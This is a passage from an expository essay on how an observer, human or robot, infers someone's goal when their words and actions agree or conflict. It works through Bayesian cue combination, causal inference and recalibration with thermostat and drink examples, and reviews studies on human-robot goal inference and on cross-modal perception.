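The causal inference model treats the words and the action as separate pieces of evidence. In the model, the housemate hears a request, reads a dial, and only then compares them. If the request affects how the housemate reads the dial, the two are no longer separate evidence.

McDonough, Parrotta and colleagues (2025) reported a small effect of this kind in *Observers translate information about other agents' higher-order goals into expectations*. They showed people a hand resting in front of two objects, such as a doughnut and a hammer, and played a statement such as "I'm really hungry!" The hand then reached towards one of the objects or the space between them, and vanished partway. Participants clicked where they had last seen the fingertip.

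Each of the three experiments had 54 participants. In the first, they had to work out which object the person wanted before the hand moved. They then placed the fingertip 3.6 pixels further to the right when the wanted object was on the right than when it was on the left, although the movements were the same. In the second experiment, participants only listened to the statements, and the difference was 1.4 pixels. Both differences are tiny on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, and the second was at the edge of statistical significance.

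The third experiment tested whether the effect arose only because the statement drew people's attention to an object. It used statements such as "I'm really not hungry!" and asked participants to work out which object the person did not want. They had to think about the same objects as before, but the reported position of the hand did not shift towards or away from those objects. The effect in the first two experiments therefore seems to depend on what people think the person is trying to do.

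McDonough and colleagues expected the statements to matter more when the hand took the ambiguous middle path, because people should rely more on their expectations when the movement is less informative. The difference was in the predicted direction but not significant. They didn't compare averaging with causal inference, and participants reported only where the hand was, not whether the words matched the movement. Since participants answered after the hand had vanished, the words may have changed their memory of the movement instead of what they saw. Either way, the result is the same for someone who has to judge a conflict afterwards.

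In the earlier example of the person who comes in from the snow, the errors were correlated before the housemate observed anything. Here, the person's errors can be independent, and the observer introduces the correlation.

Suppose that, on the day of the large conflict, the housemate glances at the dial, which is set to 18, and later remembers it as 20, a quarter of the way towards the requested 26. If the housemate then averages the two cues with the usual weights, the estimate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 26 = 21.2 degrees instead of 19.6. The request counts twice, once directly and once by shifting the memory of the dial, so its real weight is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

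Causal inference also becomes less accurate, because shrinking the gap from 8 degrees to 6 raises the probability of a common cause from 0.04 to 0.33. The housemate may then conclude that a real contradiction was partly a slip. A shift of a quarter is surely too large for a number the housemate can read off a dial, and the shifts that McDonough and colleagues measured were very small. The risk is greater with actions that are brief and open to interpretation, such as a hand that moves towards the thermostat and stops. If the housemate can recheck the dial, or noted the setting before hearing the request, the two cues are separate again.

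## Inferring a goal from an utterance and a series of actions

The housemate can average two temperatures, but not coffee and cocoa. If someone asks for coffee and then takes the cocoa tin out of the cupboard, the housemate has to assign a probability to each possible goal. Each cue raises the probability of some goals and lowers that of others.

### Multiplying instead of averaging

Let g be a goal on the list, u what the person says, and a_1 to a_T the actions they take. If the words and the actions depend on the goal but not on each other, Bayes' rule gives:

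P(g | u, a_1, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(u | g) × ∏_t P(a_t | g)

The symbol ∝ means that the housemate still has to rescale the results to add up to one, and ∏_t means multiplying over all the actions.

Suppose coffee and cocoa are equally likely at first, asking for coffee in these words is ten times as common among people who want coffee, and taking out the tin is four times as common among those who want cocoa. The odds are then 10 to 4 in favour of coffee. If the person also starts heating milk, which is five times as common among those who want cocoa, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of cocoa.

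Multiplying two normal likelihoods gives a curve that peaks at the reliability-weighted average, so the thermostat formula is a special case of this product. Both methods assume that a single goal accounts for everything the person says and does, because every factor contains the same g.

### Rationality parameters as reliabilities

The formula needs a probability for each utterance and action under each goal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general way to get them. They treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, whether the person demonstrates a task, pushes the robot's arm, gives it an instruction or switches it off. The reward r(c) is how good option c is for what the person wants, and the person chooses it with probability:

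P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ_c′ exp(β r(c′))

An instruction has no reward of its own, so a "grounding function" links it to the robot behaviour that would satisfy it, and that behaviour determines the reward.

The number β is the rationality parameter. If it is zero, the person chooses at random. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, the person takes it 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent when β is 3. An observer who at first thinks the person is equally likely to prefer either option can infer from the choice that the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of the chosen option being the preferred one in the first case, and 20 to 1 in the second. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. The smaller the shortfall, the higher β is.

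In the thermostat example, β equals the reliability if asking for x when the wanted temperature is s has a reward of −(x − s)²/2. The formula then gives a normal distribution with variance 1/β, so β is 1/4 for the words and 1 for the hand. To combine several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities and give each kind its own β.

With categories, how much a choice reveals also depends on what else the person could have done. A very rational person who walks down the only corridor reveals nothing about which room they want. The same is true of speech. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but, as Jeon and colleagues point out, a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

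Some evidence suggests that words and choices should have different values of β. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, a 2026 experiment, found that people conveyed their preferences to AI systems more effectively by making choices than by writing instructions, apparently because they had trouble putting their preferences into words. Many didn't recognise which method suited them better, so asking a person which channel to trust is not a safe way to set β.

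Jeon and colleagues state that the product is valid only if the choices are independent once the reward is known. That assumption fails when people can decide which kind of feedback to give. In one of their simulations, a robot approaches lava, and the person can either correct its path or switch it off. Someone who switches it off has also chosen not to correct it, and a robot that takes this into account can rule out more explanations. Similarly, a person standing next to the thermostat who asks the housemate for more heat has chosen to speak instead of turning the dial, perhaps because they want permission.

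### Four gems and one instruction

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's judgements follow the product rule. Participants watched a human figure and a robot in a maze of squares. The team's goal was for the human to pick up one of four coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each door opened only with a key of the same colour. The robot could fetch keys and unlock doors but not pick up gems. At the start, the human gave an instruction such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

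The model has one part for actions and another for words. For actions, a planning program calculates the lowest-cost plan for reaching each gem from the current position. The probability of an action follows the same formula as in Jeon and colleagues' model, with a "temperature" T equal to 1/β. At T = 1, the value the researchers chose, an action that adds two units of unnecessary cost to the remaining plan is 7.4 times less probable than the best action.

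To estimate how probable the words are for each gem, the program takes the most efficient plan for that gem and picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key. It assumes the human speaks with a probability of 0.95 if there are any such actions and 0.05 if there are none, so any utterance favours the gems that require help by 19 to 1. GPT-3 Curie, an early language model, then gives the probability of the exact sentence as the continuation of a prompt, which contains the actions to mention and seven examples of how to turn such actions into requests.

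The model starts with equal weights for the four gems, multiplies each by the probability of the instruction, and multiplies again after every move. In one maze, the green gem was within the human's reach, the red gem was nearest to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems were nearest to a blue door. The request to unlock the blue door immediately made yellow and blue the main candidates for the model and for people. Later moves by the robot and the human distinguished between those two.

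The researchers used 20 combinations of instruction and movement. Sixty people saw the movements with the instructions, and another sixty saw only the movements. At four or five points along the way, everyone selected the gems they thought were likely to be the goal. The table shows the average probability of the true goal.

| | Before any move | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
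| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, without instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, without instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The model's probabilities correlated with people's average answers at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. Both correlations are high, but the first is less impressive because a model that ignored the instructions still reached 0.87 against the answers of people who had heard them. It could do so because the moves had made the goal clear by the end of each sequence.

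The words and actions never clearly conflicted. Ying and colleagues wrote each instruction to suit the moves that followed it, and they describe no case in which the human asked for help with one gem and then went for another. The model also treats the human and the robot as a single mind with one goal, so it cannot represent two separate goals. The experiment is good evidence that people combine words and actions that complement each other. It cannot show whether people would still multiply the two likelihoods if the cues conflicted, because causal inference gives almost the same answers when the cues agree.

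It also provides little evidence about how people weight the two channels. The researchers fitted T for the actions, but the speaker in the model always describes the most efficient plan. They acknowledge that this is too rational, since real speakers leave things out or describe a worse plan.

### An assistant that has to act on its guess

The observer in Ying and colleagues' experiment only watched, but in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built a robot assistant, CLIPS, that infers the goal and then helps. In one of their simulated household tasks, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, but CLIPS can infer the number from the plates.

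A helper that acts in the same scene as the person has to leave its own actions out when it infers the person's goal. If CLIPS treated its own actions as evidence, a robot that had not moved yet could conclude that the person wants something that requires no help. CLIPS therefore multiplies only the probabilities of the person's words and actions. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that are still possible, without first settling on one.

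CLIPS also allows β for the actions to vary. It considers 33 values, from 1/8 to 32, and estimates how rational the person would have to be for each goal. This has much the same effect as a heavy-tailed distribution. If the noise at the thermostat were normal but the housemate had this kind of prior (a gamma distribution) over its reliability, the result would be Student's t distribution, a standard choice for limiting the influence of outliers. CLIPS has no such parameter for the words, so in a contradiction it could attribute the person's odd actions to bad planning more easily than it could attribute the words to bad speaking.

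In the maze, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 using both words and actions, 0.55 using only the words and 0.31 using only the actions. Its plans to help were 26 per cent longer with only the words, and 68 per cent longer with only the actions, than with both. In the household tasks, the three probabilities were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. A hundred people who judged the maze problems gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67.

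Zhi-Xuan and colleagues systematically varied their 55 problems. Some instructions were ambiguous, some mentioned only part of what the person needed, and some goals remained uncertain even given both the instruction and the actions. None of the conditions they list has a person whose words contradict their actions. The closest case is a person who asks for a yellow key while walking towards a red one. This would be a contradiction if the only possible goals were the red key and the yellow key, but the possible goals are four gems, and reaching some of them takes both keys. Whether words and actions conflict therefore depends on how the observer describes the goals.

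More recent systems have mostly changed where the probabilities come from. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model proposes the goals and beliefs a person might have and estimates every probability in the formula, so nobody has to write a planner for each new setting. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses language models in a robot that builds a structure out of coloured pieces with a person whose target it cannot see. Its version of Bayes' rule treats each turn's move and message as a single piece of evidence, which avoids assuming that the two are independent. In practice, one module compares the person's moves with those it would expect for each target, and another interprets speech. The person and robot needed fewer steps with this inference than without it, but only five people took part.

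Robots that combine speech with gestures usually assume one goal too. *MIGU* (2026) forms one belief about the intended object from the words and another from the direction of pointing, then fuses them. *HINT-Blimp* (2026), for a small airship, turns both a spoken command and a gesture into a direction and treats them as the same kind of evidence about one destination. *IntenBot* (2026) accepts voice, gaze, gestures and facial expressions in any combination. It comes closer to causal inference because it requires the robot to filter out channels unrelated to the request.

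### A third goal that neither channel favours

The product can give strange results when words and actions strongly conflict. Suppose a person asks for coffee but takes out the cocoa tin and heats milk. The housemate considers three drinks, all equally probable at first: coffee, cocoa, and mocha, which contains both.

| Goal | From the words alone | From the actions alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
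| Coffee | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Mocha | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.85 |
| Cocoa | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.08 |

Mocha has a probability of 10 per cent under each channel alone but 85 per cent when the two are combined. Multiplying the two channels' probabilities gives 0.100 × 0.100 = 0.01 for mocha and 0.899 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for each of the others. Mocha is the most probable because it is the only option that neither channel makes very unlikely.

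The conclusion is sensible in this case. A person who wants mocha needs coffee, cocoa and hot milk, so they might well make this request and take these actions. The inference works by ruling out every other goal.

If tea replaces mocha and the numbers stay the same, the housemate gives tea 10 per cent after the words, because the person might have said "coffee" out of habit, and 10 per cent after the actions, because they might have picked up the wrong tin. The product still gives tea 85 per cent, although this requires two separate mistakes. The fault is in the 0.001, because by using it the housemate assumes that someone who wants coffee is 100 times less likely to take out the cocoa by mistake than someone who wants tea. There is no reason to believe this, and if the two kinds of mistake are about equally common, tea is no longer the most probable goal.

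Such small probabilities are also very hard to check. If the two entries of 0.001 are really 0.01, with the difference taken from the favourite in each column, the probability of the middle goal falls from 85 to 36 per cent. If they are 0.0001, it rises to 98 per cent. The housemate would have to watch thousands of drinks to tell these values apart, and the first two columns would look almost the same in all three cases.

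A program that takes its probabilities from a language model has the same problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, which are trained only to predict text, because models trained further to follow instructions tend to be overconfident. Base models spread their probabilities more widely, so extreme values are less common, but the small probabilities that remain may still be inaccurate.

A more general protection is to allow that a channel may be uninformative, as in the outlier model. Suppose the housemate thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the words carry no information about the goal, and the same for the actions. Each column then mixes 95 per cent of the old values with 5 per cent of an even split, so no entry is below 0.017. The middle goal now gets 29 per cent, less than either of the others. This is too cautious if the middle goal is mocha, so the housemate has to know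 what the goals are to decide whether a compromise between them makes sense.

### One goal or two

All these calculations still assume that the person has one goal. The causal inference model tests that assumption as it does for temperatures, but with sums over goals instead of integrals. For one shared goal, the marginal likelihood is:

P(u, a | one goal) = Σ_g P(g) P(u | g) P(a | g)

For two independent goals, it is P(u) × P(a). Dividing the first result by the second, and using Bayes' rule to replace P(u | g)/P(u) with P(g | u)/P(g), gives the Bayes factor, which is the strength of the evidence for one goal:

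Bayes factor = Σ_g P(g | u) P(g | a) / P(g)

The housemate needs only the conclusions they would draw from each channel separately. For the three drinks, the sum is (0.0009 + 0.0100 + 0.0009) divided by 1/3, or 0.035. The words and actions are therefore about 28 times as probable with two goals as with one. With the same prior of 0.8 for a common cause, the probability of a shared goal is 0.12.

This conclusion is much less sensitive to the tiny probabilities. Changing the 0.001 to 0.01 or 0.0001 makes the probability of a shared goal 0.25 or 0.11 respectively, while the middle goal's share of the product ranges from 36 to 98 per cent. The housemate can be fairly confident that a single goal is a poor explanation without knowing which goal would be the least poor.

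With model averaging, the goal behind the words is coffee with a probability of 0.80, mocha with 0.19 and cocoa with 0.01. For the goal behind the actions, the probabilities of coffee and cocoa are swapped. The housemate averages probabilities rather than drinks, so the result includes only drinks on the list. But a strong prior can make the compromise, mocha, the best guess again. If there is only one mug on the counter and the housemate starts 99 per cent sure that there is one goal, the probability of a shared goal is still 0.78 after the housemate considers the words and actions.

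Agreement is weaker evidence than conflict, as it was with temperatures. If both channels gave probabilities of 0.899 for coffee, 0.100 for mocha and 0.001 for cocoa, the factor would be only 2.5, and the probability of a shared goal would rise from 0.80 to 0.91. With three equally probable goals, the factor can't exceed 3, because two independent goals would match a third of the time. The formula divides by P(g) because a match is more informative when the list of goals is longer or when both channels indicate an unusual goal.

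### Thirty steps against one sentence

People usually make one statement and then take many actions. For example, somebody in an office says they are getting a coffee, which favours the coffee machine over the printer by 50 to 1. They then take thirty steps along a path that leads slightly more towards the printer. Each step is 1.2 times as probable if the printer is the goal, which is very weak evidence by itself, but the thirty steps together favour the printer by 1.2^30, or about 237 to 1. The product rule therefore favours the printer by 237 to 50, or nearly 5 to 1, despite the clear statement.

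This is right only if each step is a new decision with its own noise. More likely, the person chose a route when they set off, perhaps to avoid a colleague's desk, and most of the steps just follow it. If the thirty steps contain only five independent pieces of evidence, they favour the printer by 1.2⁵, or 2.5 to 1, and the combined odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of what the person said.

Even a weak correlation can do this. For normal noise with a correlation of ρ between every pair of n equally reliable cues, the cues carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 30 cues, a correlation of 0.17 reduces this number to about five. Raising the odds from each step to the power of 1/6 would correct the total, but the observer has to know the correlation and can't learn it from a single walk across the office.

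Counting the steps as independent also exaggerates the contradiction. Suppose the coffee machine and the printer are equally probable beforehand and p_common is 0.8. The probability that the words and the walk share a goal falls to 0.16 with thirty independent steps, but only to 0.70 with five. An observer who makes this mistake picks the wrong destination and may also decide that the person didn't mean what they said.

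Ying and colleagues noticed a related problem in their maze, where their inferences could go wrong if the human merely stood still for a few extra turns. A model that gives every turn its own factor counts a single pause several times.

### When people don't do what they say

*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with an experiment in which words and actions do conflict. Forty-two people played a cooperation game against five AI agents, six rounds with each. If both players cooperated, each got 2 points. If only one did, that player got nothing and the other got 3 points. If neither did, both got nothing. Before each decision, the person could talk to the agent. Eight language models later read the records and predicted the person's next decision, which is the hidden quantity here. The person's earlier decisions are the actions, and their announcement is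 the words.

In the rounds used for the predictions, 96 per cent of announcements promised cooperation, and people broke 28 per cent of those promises. In rounds with an announcement, adding the conversation to the record of earlier decisions raised accuracy only from 73 to 74 per cent. The average changed little because accuracy rose from 76 to 95 per cent when people kept their word but fell from 65 to 17 per cent when they broke it.

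Zhang and colleagues also looked at cases in that game where a person announced a decision before making it. The models gave the announced decision a probability of 0.13 without the conversation and 0.69 with it. People followed through 40 per cent of the time. If 0.13 was a fair starting point, the models treated the announcement as evidence of about 15 to 1 when it should have counted as about 4.5 to 1. Their β for words in the product rule was then too high by a factor of roughly 1.8.

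The eight models were fairly small, with at most 36 billion parameters, and the researchers had switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so stronger systems may do better. The models also didn't multiply explicit probabilities as CLIPS does. The result shows what can go wrong when the weight a system gives to words comes from its training instead of from measurement. It also makes the success of the earlier tests less reassuring, since a system that gives words too much weight will still do very well as long as people do what they said they would.

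### Where speech is unlike sound

A player who breaks a promise to cooperate may have made it to get the agent to cooperate, so the promise isn't purposeless noise like a blurred flash. Similarly, somebody who wants the thermostat at 22 degrees may ask for 26 because they expect the housemate to meet them halfway. Their request is precise, but it depends on both the temperature they want and how they think the housemate will respond. The housemate needs a model of bargaining to interpret it, and can't replace that model with a larger σ_W or a second preference.

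People also talk about things other than what they are doing now, such as tomorrow's plans, what somebody else wants, or how they would like to live. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises a long tradition in economics that separates stated preferences, which tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, from the preferences people reveal when they choose under real constraints. When someone says they should drink less coffee while making a pot, the words and the action may both be entirely accurate, because the words express an ideal and the action reveals a current choice. In perception experiments, by contrast, the flash and the sound are always both cues to position, even when they come from different places.

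The assumption that sources are independent is already doubtful for two people in one household, and it is even less plausible for two goals of one person, because those goals compete for the same time and often serve the same plan. A parent may make coffee for themselves and cocoa for a child every morning, so an observer who has worked out one goal knows a good deal about the other. The observer can account for this by replacing the independent prior with a table of probabilities for every pair of goals. Suppose that, when there are two goals, the words are about coffee and the actions about cocoa half the time, and the other eight pairs share the rest equally. The probability of a single shared goal in the three-drink example then falls from 0.12 to 0.04. But the housemate has to fill in the table from knowledge of the family, and with a dozen possible goals it has 144 entries.

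## Learning from repeated conflicts

Some of that knowledge can come from earlier evenings. If a person asks for 24 degrees but sets the dial to 20, they may be vague about temperatures, always ask for more than they want, or be speaking for somebody else. The housemate can't tell which from one evening, and the gap may just be chance, since noise alone puts the two cues at least 4 degrees apart on about one evening in 14. But over many evenings, the three explanations produce different patterns.

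### Three records of ten evenings

Each gap is the request minus the dial setting. If both cues come from a single wish and the housemate is right about how noisy each cue is, the gaps should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 degrees. The table shows three invented records that don't fit this pattern.

| Record | Ten gaps in °C | Mean | Standard deviation |
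|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 1, 4, 8, 3, 5, 1, 4, 6, 2 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Wide | −6, 3, 7, −2, −5, 4, 0, 6, −8, 1 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Mixed | 1, −2, 0, 8, −1, 2, −9, 1, −1, 1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

In the steady record, the gaps vary about as much as expected, but their mean is 4 degrees. Without a bias, the mean of ten gaps would have a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees, so the observed mean is nearly six standard deviations from zero. The housemate should correct for the bias before combining the cues. On the evening with a request for 24 and a dial at 20, subtracting 4 from the request raises the probability of a common cause from 0.66 to 0.87.

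The gaps don't show which channel is biased. If the person asks for 4 degrees too much, the uncorrected average is 0.8 degrees too high. But if the requests are right and the dial is always 4 degrees too low, perhaps because its scale has slipped, the same average is 3.2 degrees too low. Subtracting 4 from the requests then makes the average 4 degrees too low.

In the wide record, the average squared gap is 24, but the housemate expected 5. If there was one wish each evening, at least one channel is much less reliable than the housemate thought. The weight on the words should fall from 0.2 to 0.04 if all the extra noise is in the words, or rise to 0.83 if it is all in the hand.

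Two unrelated wishes every evening would also produce a wide scatter, with a standard deviation of 4.8 degrees. To distinguish this from noise, the housemate has to look at the temperatures themselves. If there is a single wish that varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, high requests tend to come with high dial settings. The correlation should be about 0.5 if all the extra noise is in the words, and zero if the two wishes are unrelated. Ten evenings are too few to tell these apart with any confidence, and a single wish that never changes also produces no correlation.

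The mixed record has eight gaps of 2 degrees or less and two very large ones, which suggests that the cues had separate sources on some evenings. The housemate can estimate how often by treating each gap as a draw from one of two normal distributions:

p(gap) = p_common × N(gap; 0, 5) + (1 − p_common) × N(gap; 0, 23)

The second variance is larger because it includes the variance of both wishes, 9 + 9. Multiplying these probabilities over the ten evenings gives the probability of the whole record, which is highest when p_common is 0.58. Simply counting the small gaps would give 0.8, because it ignores how often two unrelated wishes are within 2 degrees of each other.

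The estimate of 0.58 for p_common is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.27. The record is only about 1.6 times less probable if p_common is 0.3 or 0.8 than if it is 0.58, but almost 600 times less probable if it is 1. The housemate can therefore be fairly sure that there were sometimes two sources, but not how often. A hundred evenings with the same pattern would reduce the standard error to about 0.09.

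More evenings can also help the housemate decide whether the odd requests were meaningless or reflected a second preference. Jokes and slips could produce requests for almost any temperature, but requests made for the same guest should cluster around one temperature and occur only when that guest is expected.

### How the senses correct each other

In perception research, recalibration is the gradual correction of one sense by another. In the ventriloquism aftereffect, for example, people repeatedly see flashes and hear sounds a constant distance apart. Afterwards, they hear a sound played alone as shifted towards where the flash would have been.

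In *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026) argue that people recalibrate to the extent that they infer a common cause. The distance between a flash and a sound is an error worth correcting if they have one source, but it may not be an error if they have two. In the studies they review, recalibration is typically strongest at small or moderate distances and levels off or declines at larger ones.

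Hong, Badde and Landy (2021), in *Causal inference regulates audiovisual spatial recalibration via its influence on audiovisual perception*, compared this idea with two simpler rules. In their causal inference model, the observer corrects each cue by a fraction α of its distance from the final estimate. For the words at the thermostat, the rule would be:

new correction = old correction + α(ŝ_W − x_W)

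Here x_W is the request after the old correction. If the estimates omit the prior on temperatures, a housemate certain that there is only one source finds the request too high by 1.6 degrees in the small conflict and 6.4 in the large one. With model averaging, these errors shrink to 1.3 and about 0.25 degrees, so the housemate learns more from the small conflict than the large one.

Hong and colleagues had six people locate sounds and clusters of blurred blobs before and after 120 mismatched pairs. They varied the reliability of vision by changing how widely the blobs were spread. Hearing should shift less as vision becomes less reliable under one of the simpler rules, while the reliability of vision should make no difference under the other. The shift was largest at medium reliability for three people, grew as vision became less reliable for two, and shrank for one.

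Causal inference can produce all three patterns. When vision is very sharp, a given distance between blob and sound is strong evidence of two sources, so hearing shifts little. When vision is very blurred, a common source is more plausible, but the blobs hardly affect the estimate. The causal inference model fitted best for five of the six people, but this is limited support because a model that allows so many patterns is hard to refute with six people. Hong and colleagues warn that a higher common-cause prior and a faster learning rate have similar effects, so their estimates of the two may be wrong.

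Causal inference also explains how people recalibrate to conflicts in timing. In *Precision-based causal inference modulates audiovisual temporal recalibration*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2025) exposed nine people to flashes and beeps up to 0.7 seconds apart, with a different delay on each of nine days. Recalibration grew with the delay at first, then levelled off. Causal inference again fitted best, partly because people still recalibrated to some extent at 0.7 seconds. A rule based only on the probability that the flash and beep were simultaneous predicted no recalibration at that delay.

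These studies inferred people's beliefs about the source from fitted models. Kayser and Heuer (2025), in *Perceived Multisensory Common Cause Relations Shape the Ventriloquism Effect*, asked people directly. Participants located a sound that came with a flash, said whether the two had the same source, and then located another sound played without a flash. Across two experiments, with 40 people in the analysis, the flash's influence on where people located the first sound depended on their answer, but the immediate aftereffect on the second sound did not.

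This is evidence against a strict link between causal inference and recalibration. It doesn't rule out a slower link, since Kayser and Heuer tested the effect of a single pair and recalibration also builds up over many pairs. Liu, Huang and Zeng acknowledge that researchers have not established that one process controls the other. They propose using instructions or context to change people's belief in a common source while keeping the conflicts the same. If that belief controls recalibration, the aftereffect should change too.

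### Correcting a channel that was right

Recalibration can hide the evidence that it was a mistake, because it shrinks the apparent conflict between the cues. Suppose that every evening the person asks for 26 degrees for a guest and sets the dial to 18 for themselves. A housemate who is certain that both cues express a single wish moves their reading of each cue a tenth of the remaining distance towards the weighted average of 19.6 each time. After ten evenings, they interpret a request for 26 as 21.8 and a dial at 18 as 19.0.

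The corrected gap is 2.8 degrees. If the housemate now considers two sources, with a p_common of 0.8, the probability of a common cause is 0.77, compared with 0.04 without the corrections. If the guest comes in and asks for 26 directly, the housemate may conclude that the guest wants about 22.

Simulations by Li and colleagues show the same risk in perception. An observer who is certain of a common source keeps recalibrating in proportion to the perceived delay, however long it is. Causal inference reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. With p_common fixed at 0.8, the housemate would need more than forty evenings instead of ten to make the same corrections. But each correction narrows the gap, which makes the next correction larger.

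Keeping the original numbers would help, but a steady gap of 8 looks the same whether the person exaggerates or speaks for a guest with stable tastes. To tell which, the housemate needs outside evidence, such as the guest's reaction to the room or the person's requests on evenings without guests.

Outside evidence also matters in perception. In the self-motion studies that Liu, Huang and Zeng review, vision and the sense of balance shift toward each other when people get no feedback. When people get feedback on their accuracy, both senses shift in the same direction to reduce the error. An accurate sense can also shift to match one that is wrong. After experimenters displaced what young barn owls saw, the map of sounds in the owls' brains shifted to match.

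### Accuracy and felt confidence

Without a long record, the housemate may have to judge a cue's reliability by how sure they feel about it. Gao, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether a cue's influence depends on people's confidence in it or on its actual reliability, using moving dots that made 99 people feel surer but judge less accurately (*Automatic multisensory integration follows subjective confidence rather than objective performance*).

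In the "high-energy" displays, half the dots moved in one direction and 30 to 45 per cent in the opposite one. In the "low-energy" displays, a quarter moved in one direction and few or none in the other. When participants judged the dots alone, they were less accurate but more confident with the high-energy displays. In the main test, they judged whether a sound was moving left or right and had to ignore the dots, which moved in the same direction as the sound half the time. They still gave more weight to the dots in the high-energy displays (0.29) than in the low-energy ones (0.20), so the weights followed confidence instead of accuracy.

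The result depends on how one measures influence. Participants judged the sound better when the dots moved in the same direction as the sound than when they moved in the opposite direction, and this difference was larger for the low-energy displays. The high-energy dots had the larger weight only after Gao and colleagues took into account how poorly people could judge the dots' direction.

Confidence may not cause the larger weight, either. Gao and colleagues reproduced the results with a model that gave both displays the same weight. In that model, high-energy displays produce more variable signals in the brain, so more of the signals are extreme, which raises both confidence and the display's influence. The ideal weight for the dots was also zero, since participants only had to judge the sound. Gao and colleagues predict that when both cues are relevant, people will also give too much weight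 to a cue they wrongly feel sure of, but haven't tested this.

### Measuring rationality for each kind of feedback

For a robot that learns from people, the corresponding problem is setting the rationality parameter, β. Designers have often set it to 1, or to another constant, for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether a robot learns better if it estimates β separately for each kind.

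Most of their tests used simulated people who preferred some colours of grid square to others. These people demonstrated a route, compared two routes, or stopped the robot partway. To calibrate β, the researchers gave each simulated person four known sets of preferences in turn and collected five responses for each set. They chose the β that made those responses most probable, then used it to infer unknown preferences from five new responses.

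When people's feedback was very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than a β of 1. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If someone chooses an option that is 2 units worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under their true preferences is at most 0.14 when β is 1 and 0.002 when β is 3. A robot that assumes too high a β therefore nearly rules out the person's true preferences after one such mistake. If β is too low, the robot stays uncertain for longer, but correct choices still favour the true preferences.

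A fitted β was less useful against systematic errors. It helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, a robot that knew the exact bias often did much better. With the steady record, the housemate could likewise treat the constant 4-degree difference as noise and give the words less weight, but would do better to correct for it.

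Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who demonstrated routes using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from these demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could avoid relying on the clumsy demonstrations.

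More recently, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) widened the range of feedback, describing six kinds, including ratings and corrections, as choices of the sort Jeon and colleagues proposed. The experiment on stating and showing preferences also suggests that words need their own β. In Zhang and colleagues' cooperation game, the language models that trusted people's promises too much made the more harmful kind of error.

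### Calibration when nobody sees the goal

Zhang and colleagues could check each announcement against the decision that ended the round. At the thermostat, nobody sees the temperature the person wants. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people a goal, but they call it an open question how to estimate β when that isn't possible. Assigning a temperature would also make people's words look too reliable, because someone told to act as if they want 21 degrees doesn't have to translate a feeling of warmth into degrees.

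A system could instead use a third cue, such as the temperature at which the person later says they are comfortable. Let V_WA be the variance of the gap between the words and the action, V_WT that between the words and the third cue, and V_AT that between the action and the third cue. If all three cues have the same source and independent errors, the noise in the words is:

σ_W² = (V_WA + V_WT − V_AT) / 2

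Suppose these variances are 24, 25 and 3. The words then have a variance of 23, and similar calculations give 1 for the dial and 2 for the third cue. These results would show that the extra noise in the wide record came from the words. But the system would need a separate thermometer for the third cue, because an error in the thermostat's scale could affect both the dial setting and the later temperature.

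To estimate p_common, the system needs data on whom or what each cue was about, which it could get by asking the person on some evenings. In the mixed record, an evening with a reliable answer provides about as much information as three without one. The system should choose the evenings at random, since asking only after large conflicts would make it overestimate how often cues have separate sources. It should also record the room, the time and who was there, because a p_common learned when the person is alone may be wrong when guests come.

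Even if the noise stays constant, it takes about 50 evenings to estimate its standard deviation to within roughly 10 per cent. By then the season may have changed, along with the temperatures people ask for and how carefully they set the dial.

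## Acting when words and actions seem to have separate sources

After the large conflict, a housemate who knows exactly how noisy each cue is still has to choose between acting on 18.4 degrees, the estimate for the source of the actions, and 24.3 degrees, the estimate for the source of the words. Unlike a participant in a perception experiment, the housemate isn't told which estimate to use.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who is learning a new subject and keeps asking a language model for direct answers. A system that follows the person's behaviour will supply the answers, while one that follows their aim of learning will offer hints. The paper leaves open which preference should take priority. Measuring how noisy each cue is would not settle the question, because a system could know both preferences perfectly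 and still have to choose between them.

### What each setting costs

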